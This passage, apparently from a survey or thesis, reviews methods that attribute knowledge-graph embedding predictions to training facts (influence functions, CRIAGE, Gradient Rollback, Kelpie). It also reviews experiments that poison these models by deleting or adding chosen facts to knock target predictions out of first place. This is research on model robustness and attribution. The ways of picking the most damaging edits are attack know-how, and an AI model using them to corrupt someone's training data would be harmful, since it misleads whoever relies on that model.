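An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining from a single trained model. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang used it in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Write θ for all the model's parameters in one long list, and suppose that training minimises the average loss over n facts,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, θ)

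with its minimum at θ̂. Now give one fact x an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(x, θ) instead. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the share of x in the average, which is the same as deleting it. At the new minimum θ̂(ε) the gradient must again be zero:

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε g(x) = 0

Here g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x alone, in other words the direction and strength of that fact's pull on the parameters. If the new minimum is close to the old one, where ∇L was zero, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the first term into H(θ̂(ε) − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift and setting ε = −1/n gives

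θ̂(ε) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g(x)

Multiplying the shift by the target's own gradient gives the change in the target's loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues drop the constant 1/n, which doesn't affect the order of the candidates, and use

influence of x on z = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

A large positive value means that deleting x should raise the loss on z. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. For a gradient of the same size, deleting a fact moves the parameters very little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because other facts constrain them there, and much more in flat directions.

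A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. The model fits a number θ to 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The average loss has its minimum at θ = 3 and a curvature of 1, and the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The estimated shift from deleting 6 is therefore −3/4, which gives a new average of 2.25, while the true average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimated shift is a quarter too small because H still includes the deleted number's curvature. With 270,000 observations this error would be negligible, but the vector of an average word sense in WN18RR depends on only about four facts, so the error may well be noticeable.

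The Hessian H is too large to compute. DistMult with vectors of length 200 has about 3 million parameters on FB15k-237, so H would have nearly 9 trillion entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid computing it by regrouping the formula as (H⁻¹ g(z))ᵀ g(x), which is possible because H is symmetric. The vector in brackets depends only on the target, so they estimate it once and then take its dot product with the gradient of each neighbouring fact.

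To estimate v = H⁻¹ g(z), one can start from a guess and repeat the step

v ← g(z) + (I − H) v

If v stops changing, then Hv = g(z), as required. Each step needs only the product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, which software can calculate without forming H. Bhardwaj and colleagues use LiSSA, an estimator that works on random samples of the training data and takes about one pass over the data per target. The iteration converges only if H has a suitable scale, so the scale also needs tuning.

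H must also be invertible and have positive curvature in every direction. Embedding models multiply learned vectors together, so their loss is not convex, and training can stop at a point where the loss still curves downwards in some direction. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose H has curvatures of 2, 0.01 and −0.05 in three directions. With λ = 0.06 they become 2.06, 0.07 and 0.01, and the inverse weights the directions by 0.49, 14 and 100. With λ = 1 the weights are 0.33, 0.99 and 1.05. The smaller λ makes the estimate depend almost entirely on one direction, and the derivation does not determine which λ is right. As λ grows, H + λI approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking of facts approaches the one given by the plain dot product of their gradients.

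### CRIAGE's cheaper approximation

CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits), a method by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, considers facts that share the target's tail. To avoid using the full Hessian, it assumes that deleting a neighbour (h′, r′, t) of a target (h, r, t) changes only the vector of t.

In DistMult and ConvE, the score is the dot product of the tail's vector with a vector q that combines the head and the relation. In DistMult, its coordinates are simply hᵢrᵢ. If only t moves, the target's score changes by q · (t_new − t). Under binary cross-entropy, the neighbour pulls t with a strength of (1 − p) q′, where p is the probability that the model gives the neighbour and q′ combines h′ and r′. A fact with p = 0.99 pulls very weakly, because the model already fits it. Applying the same Taylor step as before to t alone gives the effect of a deletion:

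change in score ≈ −(1 − p) qᵀ (Hₜ + p(1 − p) q′q′ᵀ)⁻¹ q′

Hₜ contains only the second derivatives with respect to t, so it is a 200 × 200 matrix for vectors of length 200. In a one-coordinate example, let q = 1.5, q′ = 2, p = 0.8 and Hₜ = 1.36. The neighbour's pull is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the total curvature is 1.36 + 0.64 = 2. Removing the neighbour therefore shifts t by −0.4 / 2 = −0.2, and the target's score falls by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

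The deletion formula is the addition formula with its sign reversed. But Hₜ already includes the curvature of an existing fact, so a direct derivation for deletions would subtract the 0.64 instead of adding it, and the estimated drop would be 0.83. The discrepancy is small when t occurs in many facts, because Hₜ is then large.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that the effects on the vectors of the target's head and relation are secondary and negligible. This is doubtful for the kind of evidence that makes Ana's citizenship a sensible prediction. Deleting (Lyon, located in, France) changes the vectors for both France and Lyon, and the change to Lyon's vector affects Ana's because she was born there. CRIAGE counts only the direct effect on France. It also does not consider (Ana, born in, Lyon) as a candidate, because that fact shares the target's head and not its tail. Pezeshkpour and colleagues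 derive a matching formula for facts that share the head, but leave testing it to future work.

CRIAGE also treats a deleted fact as absent from the loss. But it assumes the training scheme of Dettmers and colleagues, in which every unrecorded tail counts as a negative. If Inês is a citizen of both Portugal and France and we delete the French fact, the query (Inês, citizen of, ?) stays in the training data with France now labelled false. The deletion therefore removes a gradient that raises the fact's score and adds one that lowers it. If the model gives the fact a probability of 0.99, the new gradient is initially 99 times as large as the lost one. An influence function that only subtracts the fact's own loss has the same problem under this scheme.

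### Similarity to the target

Similarity measures look for training facts that resemble the target, without modeling what happens when a fact is removed. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare facts by their gradients and by their feature vectors. Gradient similarity compares g(z) with g(x), on the assumption that facts that change the parameters in similar ways support each other. Instance similarity compares feature vectors, which contain the scoring function's coordinates just before it reduces them to a single number. DistMult's feature vector for a fact therefore has the coordinates hᵢrᵢtᵢ, and TransE's is −(h + r − t).

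With a for the target's vector and b for the training fact's, whether gradients or features, the measures are

dot product = a · b

Euclidean similarity = −‖a − b‖

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product of the gradients is the influence function without H⁻¹. The measures can easily disagree about which fact matters most. Suppose the target has features (2, 1), and two training facts have features (1, 0.5) and (6, −2).

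| | Fact with features (1, 0.5) | Fact with features (6, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2.5 | 10 |
| Euclidean similarity | −1.12 | −5 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The vector (1, 0.5) points in the same direction as the target's, but the dot product is higher for (6, −2), whose second coordinate has the opposite sign, because that vector is much longer. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this bias toward long vectors is why the dot product of features selected less useful facts than the other two measures did. For gradients, however, length is informative, because a fact that the model already fits well has a short gradient. Cosine similarity discards this information.

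A fact can be similar to the target without the prediction depending on it. Suppose the target is (Ana, citizen of, France). In DistMult, (Marc, citizen of, France) shares two of its three vectors with the target, while (Ana, born in, Lyon) shares only one. Instance similarity will therefore tend to pick another French citizen over Ana's birthplace. For TransE on WN18RR, the cosine measure chose a fact with the same relation as the target in 13 of 15 cases. Deleting such a fact may harm the prediction a lot in a sparse graph but hardly at all in one where thousands of similar facts remain.

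### Gradient Rollback

Each time training uses a fact, it changes the vectors of that fact's head, relation and tail. Gradient Rollback, a method by Lawrence and colleagues, keeps a running total of these changes for each fact. To estimate the influence of x on the target z, it subtracts x's total from the vectors that x and z share and recomputes z's score. The estimate is the difference between the two scores. Under this method, only facts that share an entity or the relation with z can have any influence, so explaining a prediction requires computing one new score for each of these facts, without retraining.

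For vectors of length h, the method stores 3h numbers per training fact. On FB15k-237 with h = 200, that is 163 million numbers, roughly 55 times the number of model parameters, although Lawrence and colleagues describe the storage as about the size of the model itself. The numbers take up only about 650 megabytes, so memory is no obstacle on a benchmark of this size.

Rolling back a fact's own updates ignores how the updates from other facts would have changed without it. Suppose updates from two facts move one coordinate of France's vector from 0 to 1, and each fact contributes half of the movement. Gradient Rollback estimates that the coordinate would be 0.5 without one of them. But if we retrain without that fact, updates from the other fact continue until the coordinate reaches 1, so the deletion has no effect.

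Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error of their estimate is smaller than known bounds on the stability of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. These bounds limit how far a model's output can change when one training example is missing. The proof assumes vectors of limited length, a smooth scoring function and the same starting point for training with and without the example. The result is a weak guarantee of accuracy because the stability bound already limits the true influence, so a method that estimated zero influence for every fact would also have an error within the bound.

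Lawrence and colleagues removed sets of facts that Gradient Rollback had selected, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the target's likelihood fell. They conclude that the explanations are faithful. Bhardwaj and colleagues removed one selected fact per target and found the method about as effective as random deletion. One likely reason they give is that the method sums a fact's gradients over training without considering the target, but the published method does consider it, by rescoring the target after the rollback. Their other suggestion, that training on batches of many facts makes it hard to tell which fact caused which change in the model, is more convincing. They expect the method to work only with a batch size of 1.

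### Necessary and sufficient explanations

The methods so far score each fact. Kelpie, a system by Rossi and colleagues, instead looks for a small set of facts that explains a prediction. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) describes its two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts whose removal, followed by retraining, changes the model's prediction. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that, when added to other entities, leads the model to predict the same tail for them.

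If the model relies on Ana's birthplace, (Ana, born in, Lyon) could be both a necessary and a sufficient explanation. It is necessary if France loses first place when the fact is deleted. To test whether it is sufficient, Kelpie takes people for whom the model does not rank France first, adds the fact that each was born in Lyon, and checks whether the model then ranks France first. If the model instead follows the French majority, deleting Ana's own facts would leave France in first place, so none of them would be a necessary explanation. And if the model ranks France first for everyone, there is nobody on whom to test sufficiency. Finding no explanation would therefore be a reason to suspect a shortcut.

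According to Lonardi and colleagues, Kelpie first narrows the facts about the head entity to the 10, 20 or 30 whose other entity is closest to the predicted tail in the graph. It then removes a candidate and retrains only part of the model, freezing all vectors except those of the entities and relations around the head. It tries single facts first and stops if one has a large enough effect. Otherwise it tries pairs, in order of the summed effects of their members, and continues up to sets of four. This partial retraining approximates full retraining much more closely than a Taylor expansion does, but it still misses changes that pass through the frozen part of the graph.

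An explanation is literally sufficient if a model trained on it alone makes the same prediction. Embedding models can't learn useful vectors from a handful of facts, so Kelpie instead tests the facts by transferring them to other entities. Lonardi and colleagues point out that it uses only ten entities, fewer than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237. This test also limits explanations to facts that contain the head. In their example, a chain of three facts links Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe, but Kelpie returns only the fact about Paris and Île-de-France. Ana's explanation would likewise leave out (Lyon, located in, France).

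### Checking the estimates against retraining

The best evidence that any of these estimates is accurate is the leave-one-out test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues on Nations and Kinship. They compared the estimated order of the candidate facts with the true order for ten random targets on each graph. The candidates for deletion were all neighbours of the target, and those for addition were 200 random facts with the same tail. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

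| Candidates ordered by | Nations: deletions | Nations: additions | Kinship: deletions | Kinship: additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own score | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The near-zero correlation for the model's own score suggests that the model's confidence in a training fact is a poor guide to how much a prediction depends on that fact. The score is the same whatever the target prediction, so it can hardly indicate which facts matter for a particular one. Facts the model is confident about also have only a weak effect on the vectors, as the factor 1 − p in CRIAGE's formula shows.

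CRIAGE comes close to the full influence function even though it moves only one vector. This supports the assumption that the direct effect dominates, at least among facts with the same tail. The agreement also implies that retraining noise was small in this experiment, because noise in the true changes would have lowered every method's correlation. The estimates may be less accurate on larger graphs. Both test graphs are tiny and dense, and the vectors had only ten coordinates because the full influence function ran out of memory beyond that. Entities in WN18RR have far fewer facts, so each deletion is a bigger change and a first-order approximation is more likely to fail.

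Leaving out the Hessian severely degrades the ranking on Nations and lowers the correlation on Kinship from 0.99 to 0.77. The Hessian made less difference in other experiments. *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors* (Pezeshkpour, 2022) found that using the Hessian did not change the order of the training examples on two language tasks. It also found that instance similarity correlated poorly with gradient-based measures. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise found gradient similarity about as effective as influence functions for choosing deletions on WN18RR and FB15k-237. This is a weaker test than a leave-one-out comparison because it concerns only the top-ranked fact for each target, and a method can pick a damaging fact first but still order the rest badly.

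Influence estimates can also be tested by planting errors in the graph. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one false fact to the neighbourhood of each of 100 training facts and retrained DistMult. They then used CRIAGE to find the neighbour with the least influence, assuming that a false fact fits badly with its surroundings. When the false fact had a random head and relation, CRIAGE identified it in 42% of cases, compared with 19.7% for random guessing and 16% for choosing the neighbour with the lowest score. When only the head was random, CRIAGE succeeded in 55% of cases and choosing the lowest score in 26%. The estimates are therefore informative on a task with a known answer, but in practice nobody knows in advance that a neighbourhood contains exactly one error.

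*LinkLogic* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate explanations of link predictions, and introduces a benchmark based on family relations in Freebase. These relations have known logical connections, such as that a mother's brother is an uncle, so we can list good reasons for a fact in advance. However, a benchmark of good reasons can't by itself measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If the model uses a shortcut to predict that someone is an uncle, a faithful method should report the shortcut, but it would score lower on the benchmark as a result.

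Lonardi and colleagues compared several methods on 50 predictions that ComplEx ranked first on FB15k-237. For each method, they deleted all its explanations at once and retrained the model. Without Kelpie's explanations, which averaged 3.92 facts, 72% of the predictions still ranked first. When Kelpie was limited to one fact per explanation, 78% did. A method by Zhang and colleagues shifts the head entity's vector in the direction that most lowers the target's score, then looks for facts whose scores also fall. Without its explanations, 80% of the predictions still ranked first. Deleting CRIAGE's explanations made almost no difference, with 96% still ranked first.

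Since Kelpie's full explanations are almost four times as long as the others, Lonardi and colleagues argue that neither its longer nor its shorter version is simply better. One explanation beats another only if it is more effective without being longer, or shorter without being less effective. They also report the average change in rank, which is similar for CRIAGE (0.14) and a rule-based method (0.16), but CRIAGE's figure comes mostly from a single prediction whose rank got much worse. The gap between 78% and 80% is also a single prediction. Without random deletions for comparison, the results can't show how much of any loss was retraining noise.

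### Cost and numerical failure

Bhardwaj and colleagues timed the selection of influential facts for 100 DistMult targets. The times are in seconds.

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean similarity of features | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Cosine similarity of features | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Dot product of gradients | 7.4 | 109 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 9.5 | 141 |
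| Gradient Rollback | 30 | 174 |
| Influence function | 4,752 | 4,750 |

Influence functions take about 48 seconds per target, which is practical for a sample of 100 but would take about 11 days for the 20,438 test facts in the version of FB15k-237 used. CRIAGE and the gradient measures take much longer on FB15k-237 than on WN18RR, probably because entities in FB15k-237 have more neighbours. Influence functions take the same time on both datasets because nearly all of that time is spent estimating H⁻¹ g(z), which doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

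When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied CRIAGE to ConvE, it stopped with an error and produced no estimates because the Hessian Hₜ was singular (had no inverse). Pezeshkpour and colleagues had stated that Hₜ is positive definite in practice, which would rule this out. A likely cause is that each training example contributes to Hₜ in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. If too few examples have an appreciable weight, the loss has no measurable curvature in some directions. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that other training settings might produce an invertible matrix, but that there is no systematic way to find them. Damping would remove the error, but the estimates would then depend on λ.

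CRIAGE's formula also assumes binary cross-entropy, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their models with a softmax loss. To rule out this mismatch as the reason for CRIAGE's weak results on DistMult, they repeated the comparison on a version of DistMult trained with binary cross-entropy. The Euclidean and cosine measures still selected facts that were more damaging than those CRIAGE selected.

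### Non-convex training

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training reached a minimum and that deleting a fact moves the model to a nearby minimum. These assumptions may not hold for an embedding model, because training may stop before the gradient is zero and retraining from different random vectors can produce a quite different solution. An influence function estimates how one particular solution would shift if a fact gradually lost its weight, not what a new training run would produce.

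Damping makes the formula computable here, but it doesn't resolve the objection. The results on Nations and Kinship address it better, since they show that the estimates can match actual retraining even when a model's loss is not convex. For larger models, it would make sense to average the true influence over several seeds and to calculate the estimates on several trained models. If the ranking of the candidates changes between trained models, an explanation based on a single model describes that run and not the training method. Leave-one-out tests restricted to a neighbourhood are feasible on FB15k-237. Retraining without each of the 85 neighbours of an average target, with five seeds, would take about 106 hours on one GPU, so a modest cluster could handle several dozen targets.

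Training settings are a related difficulty. Lonardi and colleagues first trained ComplEx with the settings recommended for Kelpie. The test MRR was good, at 0.365, but the loss on held-out facts rose during training, which the ranks did not show. They then chose settings under which the loss fell, although MRR dropped to 0.311. A method based on ranks may work equally well with either model, while one that takes derivatives of the loss depends on how the scores behave. Models of similar accuracy can therefore yield different explanations, and MRR alone is not enough to tell which kind of model a study explained.

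### Facts that act together

Even an exact leave-one-out value can be misleading, because it describes the removal of one fact with all the others in place. Suppose the graph records that Ana was born in Lyon and that she votes in Lyon, and the model can infer her citizenship from either fact. Deleting either one lowers France's score by 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 2.0, which is ten times the sum of the separate effects. Now suppose the model needs both (Ana, born in, Lyon) and (Lyon, located in, France). Deleting either or both lowers the score by 2.0, so the sum of the separate effects is twice the joint effect. Influence functions can't distinguish the two cases, because a first-order estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members.

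The French majority is an extreme case of redundancy, since each member on its own has almost no influence on Ana's prediction. When no single fact has much influence, it can therefore mean that the model relies on a broad regularity, which may be sound or a shortcut. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that groups of facts support many predictions on FB15k-237, where deleting single facts did less damage than on WN18RR. They cite studies of group effects in other kinds of model and leave applying them to knowledge graphs to later work.

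Kelpie partly solves the problem by testing sets of up to four facts, so it can detect that Ana's birthplace and her place of voting matter jointly. But it tries pairs in order of their summed individual effects, so it tests a pair of redundant facts only after pairs whose facts seem more important individually. Sets of four are also far too small to expose a majority.

Testing every combination is impractical because even 24 groups of facts have 16.8 million subsets. Researchers can instead train a model on a sample of these subsets and fit a second model, called a datamodel, that predicts the first model's output from the groups it was trained on. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) sets up an artificial task in which the groups are known to interact. A model learns separate relations between 31 entities and then has to combine several of them in a chain. Each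 relation that depends on the chosen subset has 372 training examples, which are available if the subset includes at least one group that supports the relation. The groups that support the same relation are therefore interchangeable, like Ana's birthplace and place of voting, while a correct answer to the chain requires all of its relations, like her birthplace and the location of Lyon. The number of training steps and the batch size are the same for every non-empty subset, so the amount of training can't explain differences in the results.

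## Experiments that edit facts around a single prediction

In most experiments with targeted edits, researchers choose test facts as targets, pick an edit near each one, usually with an influence estimate, and compare the targets' ranks before and after retraining. To save time, they usually apply the edits for all targets to one graph and retrain once.

The founding experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers picked the targets.

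### The first experiments

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, drew 100 targets at random from the test sets of FB15k and WN18, the unpruned predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, regardless of how well the model ranked them. For each target, they calculated which way to move the head's vector to lower the target's score fastest, then deleted the facts about the head that most resist this movement. They deleted four facts per target on FB15k and one on WN18. As a control, they deleted the same number of facts at random.

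The table gives the MRR of the targets. TransR is a variant of TransE that projects the entity vectors differently for each relation.

| Graph and model | Original graph | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
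| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Random deletions changed the MRR by at most 0.03. The chosen deletions lowered it by 0.06 or 0.07 on FB15k and by between 0.28 and 0.39 on WN18, even though WN18 lost only one fact per target. Additions lowered the MRR less, even though there were more of them. On WN18, six chosen additions per target lowered TransE's MRR to 0.21, compared with 0.30 after random additions. On FB15k, eight additions per target lowered it to 0.24, whether they were chosen or random.

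Zhang and colleagues also edited facts about the head's neighbours instead of the head. Deleting five of these facts per target on WN18 lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.35. But deleting five random ones raised it to 0.44, so a change of this size may be only retraining noise.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to add one false fact per target, always with the same tail as the target. Because YAGO3-10 allows about 4.5 million such additions per target, their method searches for the most damaging combined vector of head and relation, and a second network translates that vector back into an actual head and relation. The additions mostly associate the tail with the wrong type of entity, as if the graph recorded that Marc is married to France. A variant raises the score of the strongest wrong answer instead of lowering the target's, and CRIAGE-Best uses whichever of the two has the larger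 estimated effect.

In their introduction, Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that Hits@1 falls by up to 27.3% on WN18 and 50.7% on YAGO3-10. Both figures are percentage points for CRIAGE-Best applied to DistMult. They come from 100 selected targets per graph, which the model ranked first by the narrowest margins over the runner-up. The falls across the whole test set are much smaller. The table gives Hits@1 in percent.

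| Graph and targets | Model | Original graph | Random addition | CRIAGE-Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10, narrowest margins | DistMult | 100 | 87.6 | 49.3 |
| YAGO3-10, narrowest margins | ConvE | 100 | 83.0 | 54.8 |
| YAGO3-10, whole test set | DistMult | 37.0 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| YAGO3-10, whole test set | ConvE | 41.2 | 38.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18, narrowest margins | DistMult | 100 | 90.4 | 72.7 |
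| WN18, narrowest margins | ConvE | 100 | 89.7 | 78.4 |
| WN18, whole test set | DistMult | 93.1 | 91.1 | 77.9 |
| WN18, whole test set | ConvE | 93.3 | 90.1 | 79.1 |

DistMult loses 12.4 points on the narrow-margin targets of YAGO3-10 even when the added fact is random, so the choice of fact accounts for 38.3 of the 50.7 points lost. On WN18, the choice accounts for 17.7 of the 27.3 points lost.

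Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude from the whole test set that models for YAGO3-10 are more robust than models for WN18, but their results don't establish which graph produces the more robust models. DistMult loses fewer points on YAGO3-10 (10.1 against 15.2), but it starts from a much lower score there, and its relative loss is larger (27% against 16%). The edits also make up a smaller share of YAGO3-10. Adding one fact for each of 5,000 test facts, all at once, would enlarge the training data of WN18 by 3.5% but that of YAGO3-10 by only 0.5%.

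### One edit for each first-ranked target

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared many more ways of choosing an edit. They tested DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew 100 targets at random from the test facts that the model ranked first. TransE ranked only 15 test facts first on WN18RR, so they used all 15. Because the model ranks every target first before the edit, MRR and Hits@1 both start at 1.00.

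Few facts met the condition, even for better models. DistMult's Hits@1 on FB15k-237 is 0.24, but only 1,183 of the 20,438 test facts (5.8%) qualified, presumably because the correct entity had to rank first both with the head missing and with the tail missing.

Each target received a single edit in its neighbourhood. One control deleted a random neighbour of each target, and the other deleted random facts from anywhere in the graph. The table gives the targets' MRR after deletions.

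| Graph | Deleted fact | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Random, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| WN18RR | Random neighbour | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | Most similar features (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| WN18RR | Most similar gradient (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| WN18RR | Highest influence-function value | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
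| FB15k-237 | Random, anywhere | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| FB15k-237 | Random neighbour | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | Most similar features (cosine) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | Most similar gradient (cosine) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| FB15k-237 | Highest influence-function value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

### Separating the edit from the retraining

Deleting the most similar fact cuts DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 from 1.00 to 0.56, which looks like a severe loss. But most of it also occurs when the deleted facts have nothing to do with the targets. The controls split the loss into three parts:

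| Source of the loss in DistMult's MRR | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random facts anywhere and retraining | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Deleting a neighbour instead | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Deleting the most similar neighbour | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.44 |

On FB15k-237, the choice of fact accounts for about 0.10 of the loss, not 0.44. On WN18RR, it accounts for most of the loss.

The content of 100 random facts, out of 272,115, is very unlikely to account for a third of the MRR. The way the targets were selected is a better explanation. Suppose that in any training run, a model ranks 600 test facts first for certain and each of another 800 first with probability one half. The original model then ranks about 1,000 facts first, the 600 reliable ones and about 400 of the others. After retraining on the same graph, it again ranks about 1,000 facts first, but only about 800 of these were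 among the original thousand. Hits@1 over the whole test set stays about the same, but for targets drawn from the original thousand it drops from 1.00 to about 0.80 without any edit.

Several results support this explanation. On FB15k-237, Bhardwaj and colleagues found almost the same MRR after random additions anywhere in the graph as after random deletions (0.66 and 0.68 for DistMult), with a difference of at most 0.02 for each of the four models. Adding and deleting facts are opposite edits, but both involve retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who did not select their targets by rank, saw hardly any loss after random deletions on FB15k, although they made four deletions per target. In the CRIAGE experiments, DistMult lost six times as many points after a random addition on the narrow-margin targets of YAGO3-10 as on the whole test set. Facts that the model only just ranked first are the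 most likely to lose that position in another run.

The loss from retraining can vary a great deal between studies, even for the same model and graph. In the comparison by Lonardi and colleagues, 96% of ComplEx's first-ranked predictions on FB15k-237 survived the deletion of CRIAGE's explanations. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, however, random deletions left ComplEx with a Hits@1 of 0.51. Differences in training settings or target selection might explain the gap. A later study therefore needs its own control and can't just subtract 0.32 from its results.

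The remaining 0.10 is probably not just noise. For DistMult, the difference is 13 points of Hits@1 (0.52 after deleting a random neighbour, 0.39 after deleting the most similar one). This would be weak evidence alone, because each figure comes from one retrained model, but the cosine measure also did 0.07 to 0.08 more damage than random neighbours on the other three models. Its advantage on DistMult is likely to be exaggerated, because it was the most damaging of seven methods there. Influence functions did 0.04 to 0.06 more damage than random neighbours on all four models. An effect of 0.05 to 0.10 seems a fair estimate for FB15k-237.

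### The reversed fact on WN18RR

Examples in Bhardwaj's thesis suggest why a single deletion can do so much damage on WN18RR. For each of seven methods of selecting the fact to delete, she lists a target whose rank under ComplEx worsened the most. In all seven, the deleted fact is the target with its head and tail swapped. One target links the noun "departed" to the verb "snuff it" by the relation "derivationally related form". Deleting the reversed fact worsened the target's rank by almost 40,000 places in a graph of 40,559 entities.

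DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so when the reversed fact is in the training data, the model is in effect training on the target itself. This would explain why deleting the reversed fact is so damaging on WN18RR, while irrelevant deletions hardly matter. ComplEx can behave in much the same way when the relation is symmetric.

The figures for random neighbours fit this account. With about four training facts per word sense, a target has about eight neighbours. If only one of the eight matters, a random deletion removes it one time in eight. The expected MRR is then 0.97 − (0.97 − 0.25)/8 = 0.88, and the measured value is 0.87. This check is rough, since the targets may have more neighbours than average, but a few important facts among mostly irrelevant ones would produce this pattern.

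It probably also explains why so few targets were available for TransE. TransE can fit a symmetric relation only if the step for that relation is close to zero. The head itself is then the nearest candidate, so it ranks above the correct answer. The 15 targets that TransE did rank first use relations that run in one direction, such as "has part", and none uses "derivationally related form".

If the relation is symmetric, the reversed fact is an excellent reason to believe the target, so the fall to 0.25 is not necessarily a sign of unsound learning. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the fall as a security weakness, which is reasonable because anyone able to delete that one fact could displace the answer.

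Other evidence can make up for the loss of a reversed fact. Bhardwaj describes a target that links one sense of "love" to one sense of "passion". Deleting the reversed fact did not change the target's rank, which she attributes to links among the other senses of the two words.

Such redundancy seems much more common on FB15k-237. One target records that J. K. Rowling wrote the story of *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. The cosine measure selected a sensible fact to delete, that she also wrote the story of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, but the target stayed in first place. The two films share a cast, genres and nominations for similar awards, so plenty of evidence remained. Across all seven methods, the largest fall for any ComplEx target on FB15k-237 was 149.5 places.

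### Similarity, influence functions and ConvE

On the shallow models, deleting facts chosen by feature similarity did at least as much damage as deleting those chosen by influence functions. For DistMult, the MRR after deletions was 0.25 with the cosine measure and 0.28 with influence functions on WN18RR, and 0.56 and 0.60 respectively on FB15k-237. These differences are too small to rank the methods on a single run, but they don't justify the far longer computation that influence functions need.

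Similarity may work so well on WN18RR because the graph contains many reversed facts. In DistMult, a fact and its reverse have exactly the same feature vector, so the cosine and Euclidean measures will pick the reversed fact whenever it is available. The dot product, which is biased toward long vectors, did no better than random neighbours, at 0.89. Similarity might therefore not work as well on another sparse graph.

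ConvE can look more robust than it is when deletions are chosen only by feature similarity. On WN18RR, deleting the fact with the most similar features left its MRR at 0.87, no lower than after deleting a random neighbour. By this measure alone, ConvE would seem far more robust than DistMult. But deletions chosen by gradients cut ConvE's MRR to as little as 0.17, lower than any result for DistMult in the same comparison. ConvE depends on single facts just as heavily as DistMult does, but feature similarity fails to identify them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that ConvE's features are less informative because they come from the output of a deeper network. The features for a fact and its reverse also differ, because the head passes through the convolution and the tail does not.

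The older methods did worse in this comparison. CRIAGE's deletions left DistMult at 0.73 on WN18RR. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used the loss that CRIAGE assumes, they measured 0.67 after CRIAGE's deletions and 0.12 after the cosine measure's. The original publication reported 0.95 for Gradient Rollback, but Bhardwaj later found a software error and corrected the figure to 0.92, which is still no better than deleting random neighbours.

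The deletion method of Zhang and colleagues was effective on TransE but left DistMult at 0.88. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the method suits models that add vectors better than models that multiply them. The original results don't fit this explanation well, because RESCAL, a multiplicative model, had the largest fall. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because no public code was available, and they used different graphs, so the disagreement may be due more to the implementation or the data than to the type of model.

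### Additions

To create an addition, Bhardwaj and colleagues copy the most influential neighbouring fact, keep the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other with the least similar entity in the graph. If that fact is (Ana, born in, Lyon), the addition might have a film or a football club in place of Lyon. This is meant to weaken the original fact's influence without removing the fact. The table shows the MRR after one such addition per target.

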